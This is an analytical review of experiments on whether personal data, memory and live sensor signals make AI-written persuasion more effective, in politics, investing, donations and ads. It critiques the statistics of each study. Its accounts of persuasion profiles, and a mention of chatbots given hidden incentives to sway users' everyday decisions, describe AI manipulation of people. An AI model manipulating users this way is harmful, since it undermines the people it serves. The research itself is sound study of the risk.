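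This is the closest that prepared messages come to an AI system that advises someone repeatedly, and it gives some support to the idea that single-conversation experiments understate the gain. But the advantage could have grown without any improvement in the tailoring. If people read tailored letters more carefully, they absorb more from each one, and the advantage builds up over four letters even if the sender learns nothing new between them.

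### Ads matched to personality

The most famous experiments on psychological targeting used Facebook. In *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), Matz, Kosinski and colleagues reported three field experiments that reached more than 3.5 million people. They could not give each user a personality test, so they chose audiences by pages the users had liked, which other data had linked to extraversion or openness to experience. They then showed them ads written to match or mismatch that trait. Matched ads led to up to 40% more clicks and up to 50% more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalized ones.

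These are relative increases on a very low base. If one in 10,000 people who see an ad buys the product, 50% more purchases means one extra sale for every 20,000 people. That may be well worth paying for, but it is little evidence of how many people would change their minds after reading a matched argument. Comparing matched ads with mismatched ones may also overstate the gain. *Utilizing Social Media Data for Psychoanalysis to Study Human Personality* treats the experiments as impressive evidence, but notes that they covered only two traits and did not show that targeting works on everyone.

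Eckles, Gordon and Johnson (2018) raised the more basic objection that Facebook doesn't assign ads at random. An advertiser picks an audience, and Facebook's software shows the ad to the members who seem most likely to respond. The extraverts who saw the "extraverted" ad may therefore have differed from those who saw the "introverted" one. If the software found keener shoppers for the matched ads, matching would seem to work even if personality made no difference.

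Matz and colleagues replied that this was highly unlikely to explain their results. Their design gives them some support, because both kinds of ad went to both kinds of audience. If the software found better customers for one ad, or among one audience, the bias would largely cancel out. It would not cancel out if the software found better customers specifically for the matched combinations, which an algorithm that searches separately for each ad and audience could do. The experiments show that personality-matched campaigns can sell more on a platform like Facebook, but not how much of the increase came from the match between the message and the reader.

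Experiments that do control which message each person sees have given mixed results. Druckman describes two by Zarouali and colleagues, who used software to infer from people's writing whether they were introverted or extraverted. Ads matched to the inferred trait won more support for a political party than mismatched ads. But when Walker and colleagues matched messages about Brexit to people's conscientiousness or openness, they found little effect. Matching on loyalty, a moral value, worked somewhat better. In *Our intuitions about political advertising are poor*, the psychologist Tom Stafford thinks studies of personality-matched ads are either confounded or show small gains, and that campaigns would benefit more from choosing better ads.

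As with questionnaires, poor measurement of personality is probably not the main problem. *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits* cites a finding that an algorithm given 300 of someone's Facebook likes can judge their personality more accurately than their spouse can.

### Why health and advertising differ from politics

Tailoring a health letter or Facebook ad helps partly by getting the attention of people who might otherwise throw the letter in the bin or scroll past the ad. Political survey experiments remove this benefit because participants have agreed to watch the video whether it interests them or not. A chatbot conversation is more like the survey, because the person is already reading the replies. Personalization might help more when an AI system sends unprompted messages, which people can ignore as they would a letter.

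Personal facts also matter more in health than in politics. A letter can give a smoker a personal reason to quit by telling her how much she spends on cigarettes each year. Personal facts can matter in politics too, as when a tax change affects someone's income, but many arguments about immigration or foreign policy are equally good or bad for every reader.

Companies that sell things can also learn from results. Rand points out in MIT News that Facebook can see whether someone bought a widget and use this to improve its targeting, while campaigns rarely get reliable information about people's opinions or votes.

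Tappin and colleagues' results give little reason to expect much from a longer record if it only adds more facts of the kind that a survey collects. The flu-shot trials and some of the exercise research suggest that past behaviour is more useful. In the studies that *Efficacy of tailored-print interventions to promote physical activity* reviews, feedback on a person's own progress, which requires more than a single questionnaire, seemed to work better than feedback that compared them with official guidelines or with how active they thought they were.

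The most useful record might be of how the person responded to earlier attempts at persuasion. *Can Personalization Persuade?* describes work by Kaptein and colleagues on "persuasion profiles", which estimate how well different persuasive methods work on a particular individual. A system can build one from a questionnaire or from the person's reactions to its messages. Messages chosen this way had a positive effect in small real-world studies. An assistant with a long memory could collect the same kind of information from ordinary conversations, though these would rarely reveal how someone voted.

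## Single-conversation experiments on political opinions

Researchers have tested whether personal data make AI-written messages and conversations more persuasive, mostly on political opinions.

### Messages written for one reader

For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2024), Hackenburg and Margetts asked 8,587 Americans for ten facts about themselves, including their age, occupation, religion and party. GPT-4 then wrote messages of about 200 words, each on one of four issues. Most participants got a message based on one, three, five, seven or nine of their own facts. Others got a message based on false facts, or an untailored control message that GPT-4 wrote without any personal data. A final group read no message.

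The table shows the persuasive effect of each kind of message in percentage points. The bottom row is an average that gives more weight to the more precise estimates.

| Issue | Own facts | No facts | False facts | Personalization gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 6.37 | 8.03 | 1.65 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 11.94 | 4.21 | −4.65 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 8.37 | 0.96 | −2.75 |
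| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 1.07 | 0.14 | −0.66 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 6.20 | 3.12 | −1.37 |

Tailored messages did significantly worse than untailored ones on China and NATO, and about equally well on the other two issues. Across all four issues, they did 1.37 percentage points worse on average, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.226). The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to 0.8 points for the effect of tailoring, so a large gain is unlikely but a small one is possible.

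Using more facts didn't clearly help either. Each additional fact raised the effect by 0.13 pp on average, which was not significantly different from zero. At that rate, going from one fact to nine would add about 1 pp, with an implied interval of about −0.6 to 2.6 pp, so this is only weak evidence that extra facts are useless.

On NATO, messages based on correct facts about the reader beat those based on false ones by almost 5 percentage points, so GPT-4 apparently used the profile, though perhaps badly. Hackenburg and Margetts suggest that the model may misjudge what people in a group believe, or write for a stereotype of the group. They had also told it not to mention the facts directly, because people dislike being targeted. It could choose an argument to suit someone's job, for example, but couldn't openly discuss what the policy would mean for someone in that job. Readers barely noticed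 the tailoring. Those who got a message based on their own facts were only 4.3 percentage points more likely than the control group to think it would appeal most to someone "somewhat similar" to themselves.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) also found no clear advantage from customizing messages on controversial US issues. It found no clear advantage from making the exchange interactive either, though much larger experiments have since found that interactivity helps.

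### Debates with GPT-4

Hackenburg and Margetts thought personalization might help more in a conversation. The debates in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* seemed to support this. Researchers randomly assigned 900 Americans to argue for or against a proposition, such as requiring school uniforms. Each person debated either GPT-4 or another participant. Some opponents could see the person's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

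In the best-known result, personalized GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement with the opponent by 81.2% compared with human opponents who had no personal data, so the increase doesn't measure the effect of personalization alone. If 30% of people who debated those human opponents ended up above a certain level of agreement, raising the odds by 81.2% would increase that share to about 44%. GPT-4 without personal data raised the odds by 21.9%, which would give about 34%, although this difference from human opponents was not statistically significant. Human opponents did no better with personal data than without it.

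The human benchmark also varies between studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* combined 12 comparisons, including two from these debates, and found no significant overall difference in how persuasive AI and humans were.

The relevant comparison is between GPT-4 with and without the six facts. The original article reported a statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). In September 2026, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues reported in *Author Correction* that this result came from a calculation error. The personal data raised the odds by 48.7% (95% interval −2.9% to 127.6%, p = 0.07). They now say that this comparison alone can't establish that personalization gave GPT-4 an advantage.

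The correction affects the headline result more than the evidence, because the estimate was always imprecise, with only 150 debates in each of the two GPT-4 conditions. Converting odds to percentage points requires an assumption about how much opinions vary after the debate among people who started with the same opinion. With a standard deviation of 16 points, about what the UK experiments described below imply, the estimated gain is roughly 3.5 pp, with an interval from −0.3 to 7.2 pp. The debates are therefore compatible with no gain, the 0.43 pp gain found in the UK, or a gain many times larger.

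Personal data might really have helped more in these debates. The researchers told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each of three stages (opening, rebuttal and conclusion). A persuader with so little space can't make every argument, so its choice of argument matters more. The fixed stages also gave participants few chances to reveal anything useful about themselves. Salvi and colleagues found no meaningful difference in writing style between the personalized and unpersonalized versions of GPT-4. They suspected, but had not tested, that the personalized version raised different issues, which would fit a gain from choosing arguments.

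### The largest experiments

Hackenburg and colleagues' study, published in *Science* in December 2025, can measure much smaller gains. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants in total, but 42,357 different people, because many took part in more than one. Each person was randomly assigned one of 707 issues, such as whether the UK should reach net zero emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more.

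Participants rated three statements about the issue and explained their opinion in writing. They then exchanged two to ten messages with one of 19 models and rated the same statements again. About half of the persuasive conversations, also chosen at random, were personalized.

The researchers tried the three methods introduced earlier: putting the data in the prompt, fine-tuning, and using a reward model to choose replies. They fine-tuned models on 9,270 especially persuasive conversations and trained the reward model on 56,283.

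Personalization moved opinions by an extra 0.43 percentage points overall (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64). Conversations without it moved opinions by 8.5 points, so using personal data made the conversations about 5% more persuasive.

The study's supplement reports the gain for each of 11 combinations of experiment, model type and method. "Researcher-tuned" models are open models that the team trained for ordinary conversation. "Developer-tuned" models, such as GPT-4o, came with their developers' training.

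| Experiment | Models | Training or reply selection | Gain in pp (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, first conversation | Researcher-tuned | None added | 0.06 (−0.54 to 0.66) |
| 1, first conversation | Developer-tuned | None added | −0.06 (−0.77 to 0.65) |
| 1, second conversation | Developer-tuned | None added | 0.62 (0.23 to 1.01) |
| 2 | Researcher-tuned | None added | 0.25 (−0.43 to 0.93) |
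| 2 | Researcher-tuned | Fine-tuning | 0.02 (−0.81 to 0.85) |
| 2 | Researcher-tuned | Reward model | 0.89 (0.02 to 1.77) |
| 2 | Researcher-tuned | Both | 0.94 (0.06 to 1.81) |
| 2 | Developer-tuned | None added | −0.20 (−1.55 to 1.16) |
| 2 | Developer-tuned | Reward model | 0.78 (−0.60 to 2.17) |
| 3 | Developer-tuned | None added | 0.77 (0.12 to 1.42) |
| 3 | Developer-tuned | Reward model | 0.35 (−0.32 to 1.01) |

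The data give little reason to think that any of the methods is better than the others. If the 11 estimates are treated as independent, they vary about as much as they would by chance if the true gain were the same in every row. A reward model appeared to make good use of personal data in the second experiment, but in the third, the gain was smaller with a reward model than without one.

In the first experiment, the profile contained only the person's opinion and reasons. The second and third experiments added nine demographic and political facts. The precision-weighted average gain was 0.36 pp with the shorter profile and 0.49 pp with the longer one, a difference of 0.13 pp (interval about −0.29 to 0.55). This comparison is rough because the models and methods also changed between the experiments, but it gives no sign that the extra facts helped much.

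Dropouts had little influence on the result. In the third experiment, 3.6% of people in personalized conversations left before giving their final opinion, compared with 3.0% in other conversations. When the researchers assumed that people who left had not changed their minds, the overall gain was 0.41 percentage points.

An ordinary experiment is very unlikely to detect a gain this small. With a standard deviation of 16 points, researchers would need about 43,000 people, half of them in personalized conversations, to have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.43 pp. Null results from smaller experiments can help rule out a gain of several points but not one of half a point, so they are compatible with the *Science* study.

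Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that their results support theories in which people differ little in how they respond to different messages. As the theory section showed, the same small gain could also occur if people differ more but the profile predicts those differences badly.

### How much a conversation reveals

In the same experiments, switching from a fixed message to a conversation added about seven or eight times as much persuasion as personalization did. The fixed messages moved opinions by 6.1 pp for GPT-4o and 6.9 pp for GPT-4.5. The study reports that conversations were 41% and 52% more persuasive, respectively, but the 2.94 pp that conversation added for GPT-4o is 48% of 6.1 pp.

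Part of this advantage may come from adapting to what the person says. Participants had just written down their reasons, so those reasons were fresh in their minds when the conversation began. The written reasons were probably the most useful part of the profile, but also the part the control model could most easily learn by itself.

Still, responding to the individual may not be the main reason conversations work better. The researchers told some models to find out which moral values the person held and present the issue in those terms. This clearly tailors the argument within the conversation, but it was 0.78 pp less persuasive than telling the model to be as persuasive as possible. Deep canvassing, which also starts by asking about the person's views, was 1.53 pp less persuasive.

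Models made fewer factual claims under both approaches. In the third experiment, they made about two checkable claims per conversation under either of these instructions, compared with four under the basic instruction and 22 when told to concentrate on information. Across all the instructions, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 pp more persuasion. At that rate, the gain from the whole profile was about the same as the gain associated with one or two extra claims. The claims may not have caused the added persuasion, since the instructions also differed in other ways.

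The researchers could use their existing data to estimate how much personalization helps in fixed messages. They personalized about half of these messages, but their estimates of the gain cover only conversations. If conversation can substitute for a profile, personalization should help more in fixed messages, where the model can't ask questions or respond. However, the fixed-message groups were small, so only a large difference would be detectable.

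### When an analysis and an experiment disagree

In *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), Lin and colleagues studied conversations about the 2024 US presidential election in which an AI argued for either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. According to the *Peer Review File* published with the article, brief conversations moved candidate preferences by about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. An analysis done afterwards found that conversations with more personalized responses tended to be more persuasive, but the researchers found no significant difference when they compared the usual AI with a non-personalized control.

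Both results can be correct. A referee pointed out in the *Peer Review File* that the analysis of strategies was only correlational. The AI's replies depend partly on what the participant writes. Someone who explains their worries at length gives the AI more to respond to, and may also be more willing to reconsider.

Suppose half of the participants are engaged and move by 6 pp, the other half move by 2 pp, and personalized replies have no effect on either group. If 80% of engaged participants and 20% of the others receive personalized replies, the average effect will be 5.2 pp in personalized conversations and 2.8 pp in the rest. Comparing the two afterwards would show a 2.4 pp difference that personalization did not cause. Random assignment avoids this problem because engaged participants are as likely as the others to receive personalized replies.

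The two approaches may also measure different things. A rating of how personalized a conversation was can reflect any response to what the person said. If an experiment withholds only the information collected beforehand, the AI in the control group can still adapt during the conversation. Personalized replies could then be persuasive even if a stored profile doesn't make them more so.

The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that the gain was zero, because detecting half a point takes a lot of people, so the *Science* study is better evidence about the size of the gain. Lin and colleagues' experiment mainly shows that the correlation in their other data is a poor guide to how much a profile would add.

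### What the profiles left out

The *Science* study makes it unlikely that personalization adds more than about 1 percentage point to persuasion on average when a model from early 2025 or before has only a short profile and one conversation. The estimate covers hundreds of issues and several ways of using personal data, so the small gain probably isn't due to an unlucky choice of topic or prompt. Gains could still be larger for some people or issues.

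The profiles were limited. In the UK experiments, the researchers measured political knowledge with two multiple-choice questions about Parliament. The nine facts given to the model did not cover the person's job, family, health or neighbourhood, unless the person mentioned them in their reasons. Hackenburg and Margetts did collect people's occupation and location, but told GPT-4 not to mention them. These experiments therefore tested the choice of arguments much better than they tested framing.

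None of the profiles contained a long history of the person's conversations or behaviour. The experiments compared one fact with nine, or written reasons with reasons plus nine facts, so they provide little evidence about what a year of chats would add.

The experiments didn't test repeated contact either. In the first UK experiment, researchers asked people for their opinions again a month later and found that 36% to 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained. But this measured how long the effect of one conversation lasted, not whether a system could improve on it in the next. Although many participants had several conversations during the study, the profiles included nothing from earlier ones.

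The *Science* study can't show whether later models gain more from personal data. Its last experiment ended in May 2025, and its newest models were GPT-4.5, Grok-3 and a March 2025 version of GPT-4o. Larger models were generally more persuasive when the researchers trained them in the same way, but that finding is about overall persuasiveness, not the gain from personal data.

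## Experiments on advice, purchases and donations

Personalization might add more to advice about money, purchases and other personal decisions than to political arguments. An investor's age affects how much risk makes sense, for example, but knowing a voter's age doesn't help much in an argument about sanctions on China. Hackenburg and Margetts expected other researchers to find an advantage for AI personalization, despite their own null result.

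AI companies already collect this kind of information. In June 2026, OpenAI introduced a feature that lets ChatGPT users connect their financial accounts and save "financial memories". OpenAI's example compares two answers to someone who wants to save money. Both recommend spending less and automating savings, but the personalized answer uses the person's location and salary to present the advice.

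### The same case, framed around someone's life

Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026), in *Annie, Are You Okay?*, tested whether such framing changes decisions. They asked 240 Americans with some investing experience to rank three drug companies as long-term investments and explain their choice. The researchers chose real companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order, and hid their names. In a conversation of up to ten minutes, GPT-5.4 then argued for one of the six possible rankings. The researchers rotated these rankings among participants, regardless of each participant's initial choice. Participants then ranked the companies again.

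For half of the participants, the model received a summary of their values and eight facts: age group, gender, ethnicity, education, occupation, location, household income and living situation. It had to connect every reply to at least one concrete fact about the participant's life. Independently, the model matched its style to the personality of half the participants, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. The recommendation, the evidence and the order of the arguments were the same in the four resulting groups.

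The table shows how many people changed their ranking. Each of the four groups had 60 people.

| Manner of speaking | No personal facts | Personal facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.7% | 55.0% |
| Matched to personality | 43.3% | 63.3% |
| Both groups together | 35.0% | 59.2% |

People can change their ranking without moving closer to the AI's, so Rahman and colleagues also measured how far each person moved toward the AI's ranking, on a scale where the largest possible move was 4. The average move was 0.98 without personal facts and 1.48 with them. Personal facts roughly doubled the odds of a larger move (odds ratio 2.04, 95% interval 1.23 to 3.38).

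People moved about as far toward the AI when it matched their manner of speaking (1.22) as when it did not (1.25). This was a weaker test than the one of personal facts, because matching raised people's sense that the AI spoke in a way that suited them by only 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, while personal facts raised their sense that the advice fitted their situation by 2.2.

People who received the personal framing didn't rate the AI as significantly more correct, trustworthy, intelligent or likeable, but they did say it had influenced them more. The framing apparently worked without increasing their trust in the AI, and they changed their rankings even though they noticed its influence.

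The control condition was hard to beat because the untailored model also received each person's first ranking and their reasons for it. The personalized model in the first UK political experiment had little more information than that. Rahman and colleagues therefore measured how much facts about someone's life add when the AI already has that person's reasoning. They also tested framing almost on its own, which the political experiments hardly did.

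However, the instructions for using personal facts also made the replies more concrete. The control model had no instruction to connect share prices to anyone's life. Even without personal data, a story about an invented teacher saving for retirement might also have persuaded people more than plain figures.

Another measure in the study gives more reason for caution. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to invest in each company. Their rating of the AI's top choice rose by 16.0 points without personal facts and 17.5 points with them, a difference of 1.5 points (interval roughly −4.5 to 7.5). The gap between the AI's top and bottom choices grew by almost the same amount either way (27.4 and 27.6 points). If personal framing had made the AI's case much more convincing, these ratings would probably have differed more between the two conditions. The personal facts may instead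 have led people to reorder three similar options without making them any keener to buy. The investments were also hypothetical, so participants risked no money by switching.

### Personal references that don't help the argument

Yazan and colleagues used the same model, GPT-5.4, in their experiment on a fictional city's flood-protection budget, but the untailored assistant with a neutral tone persuaded people most. They measured persuasion by how far people's confidence in the experts fell on a 100-point scale.

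| Tone | No personal framing | Personal framing |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 11.5 pp | 4.4 pp |
| Warm | 4.0 pp | 8.2 pp |

After adjusting for differences between the groups, Yazan and colleagues estimated that personal framing made the neutral assistant 7.6 pp less persuasive (interval 1.0 to 14.2). Warmth, which here meant greetings, praise and emojis, reduced persuasion by a similar amount when there was no personal framing. Personal framing seemed to make the warm assistant 4.1 pp more persuasive, but this estimate could easily be due to chance. Averaged over both tones, the effect of personal framing on persuasion was −1.7 pp (interval −6.4 to 2.9).

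The harm didn't extend to people's decisions. Among participants who had first approved the experts' budget, 55% of those who got personal framing later rejected it, compared with 59% of the others. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large gain from this kind of framing, but weaker evidence that it generally backfires.

The assistant may have done worse than the stock adviser because of how it mentioned people's backgrounds. It introduced its analogies with "Let me explain it based on your background in". The researchers had also told these participants beforehand that the assistant would use their details. This could have made the tailoring feel like a sales technique. In the stock experiment, the model worked personal details into its arguments, and the researchers didn't tell participants that it would.

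The references also contributed less to the argument than facts such as income and age, which are reasons to prefer one investment over another. The personal framing added about 21 words per answer that had nothing to do with the budget. Psychologists have found that irrelevant information can weaken the effect of relevant information (the dilution effect). Dilution can't be the whole explanation, because the warm assistant's answers grew by the same amount and didn't become less persuasive. Yazan and colleagues suggest that personal remarks may have suited a warm assistant and clashed with a neutral one, but they didn't test any of these explanations.

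The stock adviser openly referred to people's backgrounds in every reply, so such references can't be the problem by themselves. More plausibly, they help when they give the person a reason to decide differently and hinder persuasion when they don't. This would also fit the null result of Hackenburg and Margetts, who told GPT-4 not to mention people's details at all. Yazan and colleagues cite another experiment consistent with this explanation. Yang, Kagawa and Baba matched an AI's explanations to the criteria people used for their own decisions, which increased agreement with the AI's advice in two of three tasks.

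*The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) covers a wider range of everyday advice, with 1,035 conversations in which the chatbot could have hidden incentives. It personalized on demographics, values and personality together, so it can't show which of them matters. It also tested whether language models could predict how much a person's beliefs would change, and the best models' predictions had correlations of about 0.3 to 0.5 with the actual changes. A model could reach that figure just by identifying people who are easily persuaded, so it isn't the r in the formula for the personalization gain.

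### Donations

In *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, researchers gave US participants a ten-cent bonus to divide between themselves and six cancer research charities. Each participant read six short social media posts, one for each charity. GPT-4.5 wrote three and people wrote the other three. In each set of three, one post suited the participant's age group, gender, politics and religiosity, one suited a different kind of person, and one was generic.

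The first study had 658 participants and found no significant advantage for personalized posts over generic ones. In the second, with 642 participants, each personalized post received an average of 13.7% of the bonus, compared with 11.1% for each generic post, counting AI and human posts together. The researchers think personalization worked better in the second study because the human writers were addressing people like themselves.

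That explanation can't apply to the AI's posts, which the researchers reused from the first study. For these posts alone, the advantage of personalization wasn't statistically significant in either study (p = 0.765 and p = 0.059). The reported statistics imply gains of about 0.7 and 2.7 percentage points of the bonus, which average out at 1.5 points (interval about 0 to 3). Both studies are compatible with this small gain, so they don't really conflict.

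Falsely personalized AI posts, which used wrong personal data, got fewer likes than generic ones in both studies, and people rated them as less persuasive. But the difference in donations between the two kinds of AI posts wasn't significant in either study. In the second study, falsely personalized posts received 11.0% of the bonus each, almost the same as generic ones.

The charities were also competing for the same ten cents, so a personalized post could win money that would otherwise have gone to another charity. The experiment therefore doesn't show that personalizing every appeal would make people more generous. An experiment by White and colleagues, mentioned in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale*, found that personalized AI conversations increased donations. But its control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic, so the increase includes the effect of everything in the conversation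 that encouraged giving, not only the personalization.

### Ads matched to personality

Matz and colleagues report some of the most positive results for AI personalization. In seven tests with 1,788 participants in total, personalized messages from ChatGPT were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones. According to Rahman and colleagues, the messages still worked when people knew that an AI had written them to match their personality.

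The tests averaged about 255 people each, enough to detect a fairly large effect but not one as small as the gain in the UK political experiments. The iPhone tests also can't separate the benefit of a matching ad from the harm of a mismatched one, as the discussion of theory explained.

In *LLM-Generated Ads*, Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues (2025) showed 400 people a one-line ad for a fictional phone. GPT-3.5 or a human had written each ad for people high in either openness to experience or neuroticism. Participants rated how likely they were to buy the phone and then took a personality test.

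| AI-written ad for people high in | Intention to buy, people with the trait | Intention to buy, other people |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 4.14 out of 5 | 3.69 |
| Neuroticism | 3.77 | 4.15 |

The difference was statistically significant for the openness ad but not for the neuroticism ad. But these figures compare different people who saw the same ad, and people high in openness may give higher ratings to any ad for a new phone, whatever its wording. The experiment also had no generic ad, so it can't measure the gain from personalization.

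When participants saw all four ads together, they chose one of the two openness ads about 58% of the time. Personalization can add less when people generally favour the same ads.

Meguellati and colleagues then showed 800 people ads that weren't personalized and instead used general techniques, such as expert endorsements. Participants preferred the AI's ads to human ones by 59% to 41%. The two experiments aren't directly comparable, because this one used newer AI models and gave each ad its own picture as well as its own text. Still, the clearest advantage for AI in this research came from ads that used no personal data.

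### Live signals from the body

A profile describes what someone is usually like, but heart rate and pupil size change during a conversation, so they might help an AI tell how someone is reacting to a particular argument. As the theory section explained, data about a person's responses could be much more useful than more facts about their background. *Sensed but Not Told* tested this idea with 24 people wearing virtual reality headsets with built-in sensors.

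Each participant had four spoken conversations in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against one of their opinions. In two of them, the model received measurements of how much the participant's heart rate and pupil size had varied since its last message. The researchers told participants about the sensing halfway through the session.

Before that point, people rated the chatbot with sensor data 1.42 points more persuasive than the one without, on a seven-point scale. Across the whole session, they also moved 0.57 points further toward its position on another seven-point scale (interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point toward the chatbot's position in 25 of 47 conversations with sensor data, compared with 12 of 46 without.

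A shift of 0.57 points is about 9.5% of the scale's range, or about 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is larger than the 8.5 pp total effect of an untailored conversation in the UK political experiments. However, the interval for the shift runs from about 1 to 18 pp, so the true gain could be far smaller.

It is also unclear whether the sensor data caused the difference. When the researchers removed the data, they also removed the instructions to infer the person's state and choose a suitable tone. In addition, about 68% of the model's replies contained a question mark in conversations with sensor data, compared with 92% in those without. People may have found the model more persuasive with sensor data because it made more statements and asked fewer questions.

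In a small preliminary test, the researchers did separate the effect of the data from that of the instructions. Judges checked the model's replies for signs that it had adapted to the person's emotions. They found them in 99.6% of cases when the model had both the data and the instructions, 15.1% when it had only the instructions and 2.8% when it had only the data. So the sensor data changed what the model wrote. But made-up readings might have changed its tone just as much, because the judges did not assess whether it had read the person correctly. They also did not assess whether the changes made it more persuasive.

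### How much the kind of decision matters

These experiments used different scales, but dividing each gain by the standard deviation of its outcome makes the gains roughly comparable. The table includes only comparisons with an untailored control. The figures are approximate, and the one for UK politics assumes a standard deviation of 16 points, as before.

| Experiment and outcome | Personalization gain in standard deviations (95% interval) |
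|---|---|
| Stocks, movement toward the AI's ranking | 0.32 (0.07 to 0.57) |
| Stocks, likelihood of buying the AI's top choice | 0.06 (−0.19 to 0.32) |
| Flood budget, loss of confidence in experts | −0.07 (−0.27 to 0.12) |
| Flood budget, switching to rejection | −0.07 (−0.30 to 0.16) |
| Donations, AI posts in both studies | 0.08 (about 0 to 0.15) |
| UK politics, agreement | 0.03 (0.01 to 0.04) |

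The estimated gain for stock rankings is about twelve times the political one, and even the bottom of its interval is higher than the political estimate. But this estimate is probably too high. With 240 participants, an estimated gain has to be at least 0.25 standard deviations to be statistically significant, so any significant result from an experiment of this size will look large. If the true gain were as small as in UK politics, about one such experiment in 25 would still produce a significant gain by chance.

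Luck alone is still not the most likely explanation for the ranking result, because Rahman and colleagues registered their plan in advance and the result remained significant after they corrected for testing many outcomes. A real gain smaller than 0.32 seems more likely than either no gain or the full 0.32.

The evidence that personalization works better for investment advice than in the flood experiment comes mostly from one outcome in one experiment, the stock rankings. The gain in those rankings was 0.39 standard deviations larger than the gain in confidence in the experts. A difference at least that large would occur by chance only about 2% of the time if the true gains were equal. When the ratings of the AI's top stock are used instead of the rankings, the difference is only 0.13 standard deviations, which could easily be due to chance.

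People's ratings of how persuasive a message is are weaker evidence than changes in their opinions or decisions. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment by Eder, Lechner and Jakesch in which people rated chatbots that shared their opinions as the most persuasive but changed their minds least after talking to them. This weakens the evidence from the iPhone ads and from the 1.42-point rating in the sensor experiment.

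People might also change their minds more easily about unfamiliar stocks than about politics, whether or not the personal facts used to persuade them are relevant. That could make every kind of persuasion more effective, including personalization. But participants in the flood experiment had no settled opinions either, and personal framing brought no overall gain, so loosely held opinions don't seem to be enough to make personalization work.

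On balance, the relevance of the personal facts explains the differences better than the topic does. This explanation is tentative because none of these experiments varied only the relevance of the facts.

If the gain in the stock experiment is real, it also didn't require a long memory, since the model had only a thin profile and at most ten minutes to work with. An assistant that knows someone's income, age and household may already have much of what it needs to frame investment advice persuasively, and a year of chats about other things might add little. A longer record would help more if it included facts relevant to a decision that a short questionnaire would miss, such as a debt the person is worried about or a plan to retire early.

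## What long personal records contain and predict

An assistant can use what someone said months ago about a debt or a retirement plan only if it still has a record of it and can find that detail in the record. Researchers have studied what such records contain and whether they help predict which messages will change someone's mind.

### What ChatGPT's memory contains

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the saved memories of 80 ChatGPT users. Each had been active for at least 90 days and had at least 100 conversations. The users requested copies of their data under European data protection law and donated them.

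Only 65 of the 80 users had any saved memories. They had 2,050 entries in total, about 32 each. Just 4% of entries followed a message in which the user asked ChatGPT to remember or forget something. ChatGPT created the other 96% without such a request. The researchers identified requests by looking for words such as "remember" and "save". *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026), which used a similar method, found that loose matching mistook questions like "do you remember the news?" for commands, while strict matching missed commands containing typos. Such errors are unlikely to change the finding that ChatGPT created most entries without being asked.

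About 52% of the entries contained psychological information. Nearly three-quarters of these recorded a desire (a preference or goal, such as wanting to make meaningful changes in life). Only 11% recorded a belief, even though beliefs included people's values and views of themselves. Entries recording a belief made up about 6% of all entries, or fewer than two per person.

Most entries were accurate. Dash and colleagues describe 84% as directly grounded in what the user had said, but that figure is the average share of an entry's words that also appeared in the user's messages or earlier memories. It is generous because common words count as matches. A stricter check using GPT-4o classified 77% of entries as repeating or paraphrasing something the user had said, 14% as logical inferences, and 9% as having weak support or none. For example, after one user asked for "bands like Nirvana", ChatGPT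 saved a note that the user likes Nirvana.

Omissions in the entries would therefore hinder a persuader more than errors would. Goals and plans are useful for framing. If a memory records that someone is saving for a house, an assistant can present the driving charge as leaving them with less or more money for it. For choosing arguments, it would be more useful to know why the person holds an opinion, how firmly they hold it, and which arguments they have already heard and rejected. The analysis didn't count entries about reactions to arguments, but it found so few beliefs of any kind that there can't have been many.

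These entries came from ChatGPT's saved notes. Its newer memory also uses past conversations, which may contain the reasons and reactions that the notes leave out, but the software would still have to extract them correctly.

Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, found that inferring facts about users is harder from real conversations than from the artificial ones researchers often use for testing. They had a model list facts about real chatbot users and asked people to check them against the conversations. More than half of the doubtful facts were overgeneralizations, such as concluding from one translation request that someone "is learning French". In another case, the model took a fictional cover letter as evidence that the user had five years of marketing experience.

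Models also judged 20% to 40% more facts to be relevant to a new question than people did. That matters for persuasion because irrelevant personal details may have weakened the assistant's case in the flood-protection experiment. When models used the relevant facts to personalize their answers, people judged the result no better than a generic answer in 54.6% of cases.

Better software could fix some of these problems. In a small test with 250 facts, a program flagged the doubtful ones and the model revised them, which raised the share that people accepted from 58% to over 90%.

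### Finding the useful parts of a record

Change My View is a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to replies that change their view. Many of these posters have years of earlier posts and comments on Reddit, so researchers can test whether a person's history predicts which replies will earn a delta.

Park, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles*, developed a method for this using 1,676 posts by 1,326 people. Each person had written at least 15 earlier posts or comments. The method has four steps:

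1. A language model reads the new post and writes a question about the poster that the post doesn't answer. For a post about healthcare, it might ask whether the poster puts individual autonomy above collective benefit.
2. A search finds the old posts and comments closest in meaning to that question.
3. A second model, the profiler, summarizes them as a short list of traits relevant to the topic.
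4. A third model, the predictor, receives the post, a reply and the profile. It takes the role of the poster and answers yes or no to whether the reply would change their mind.

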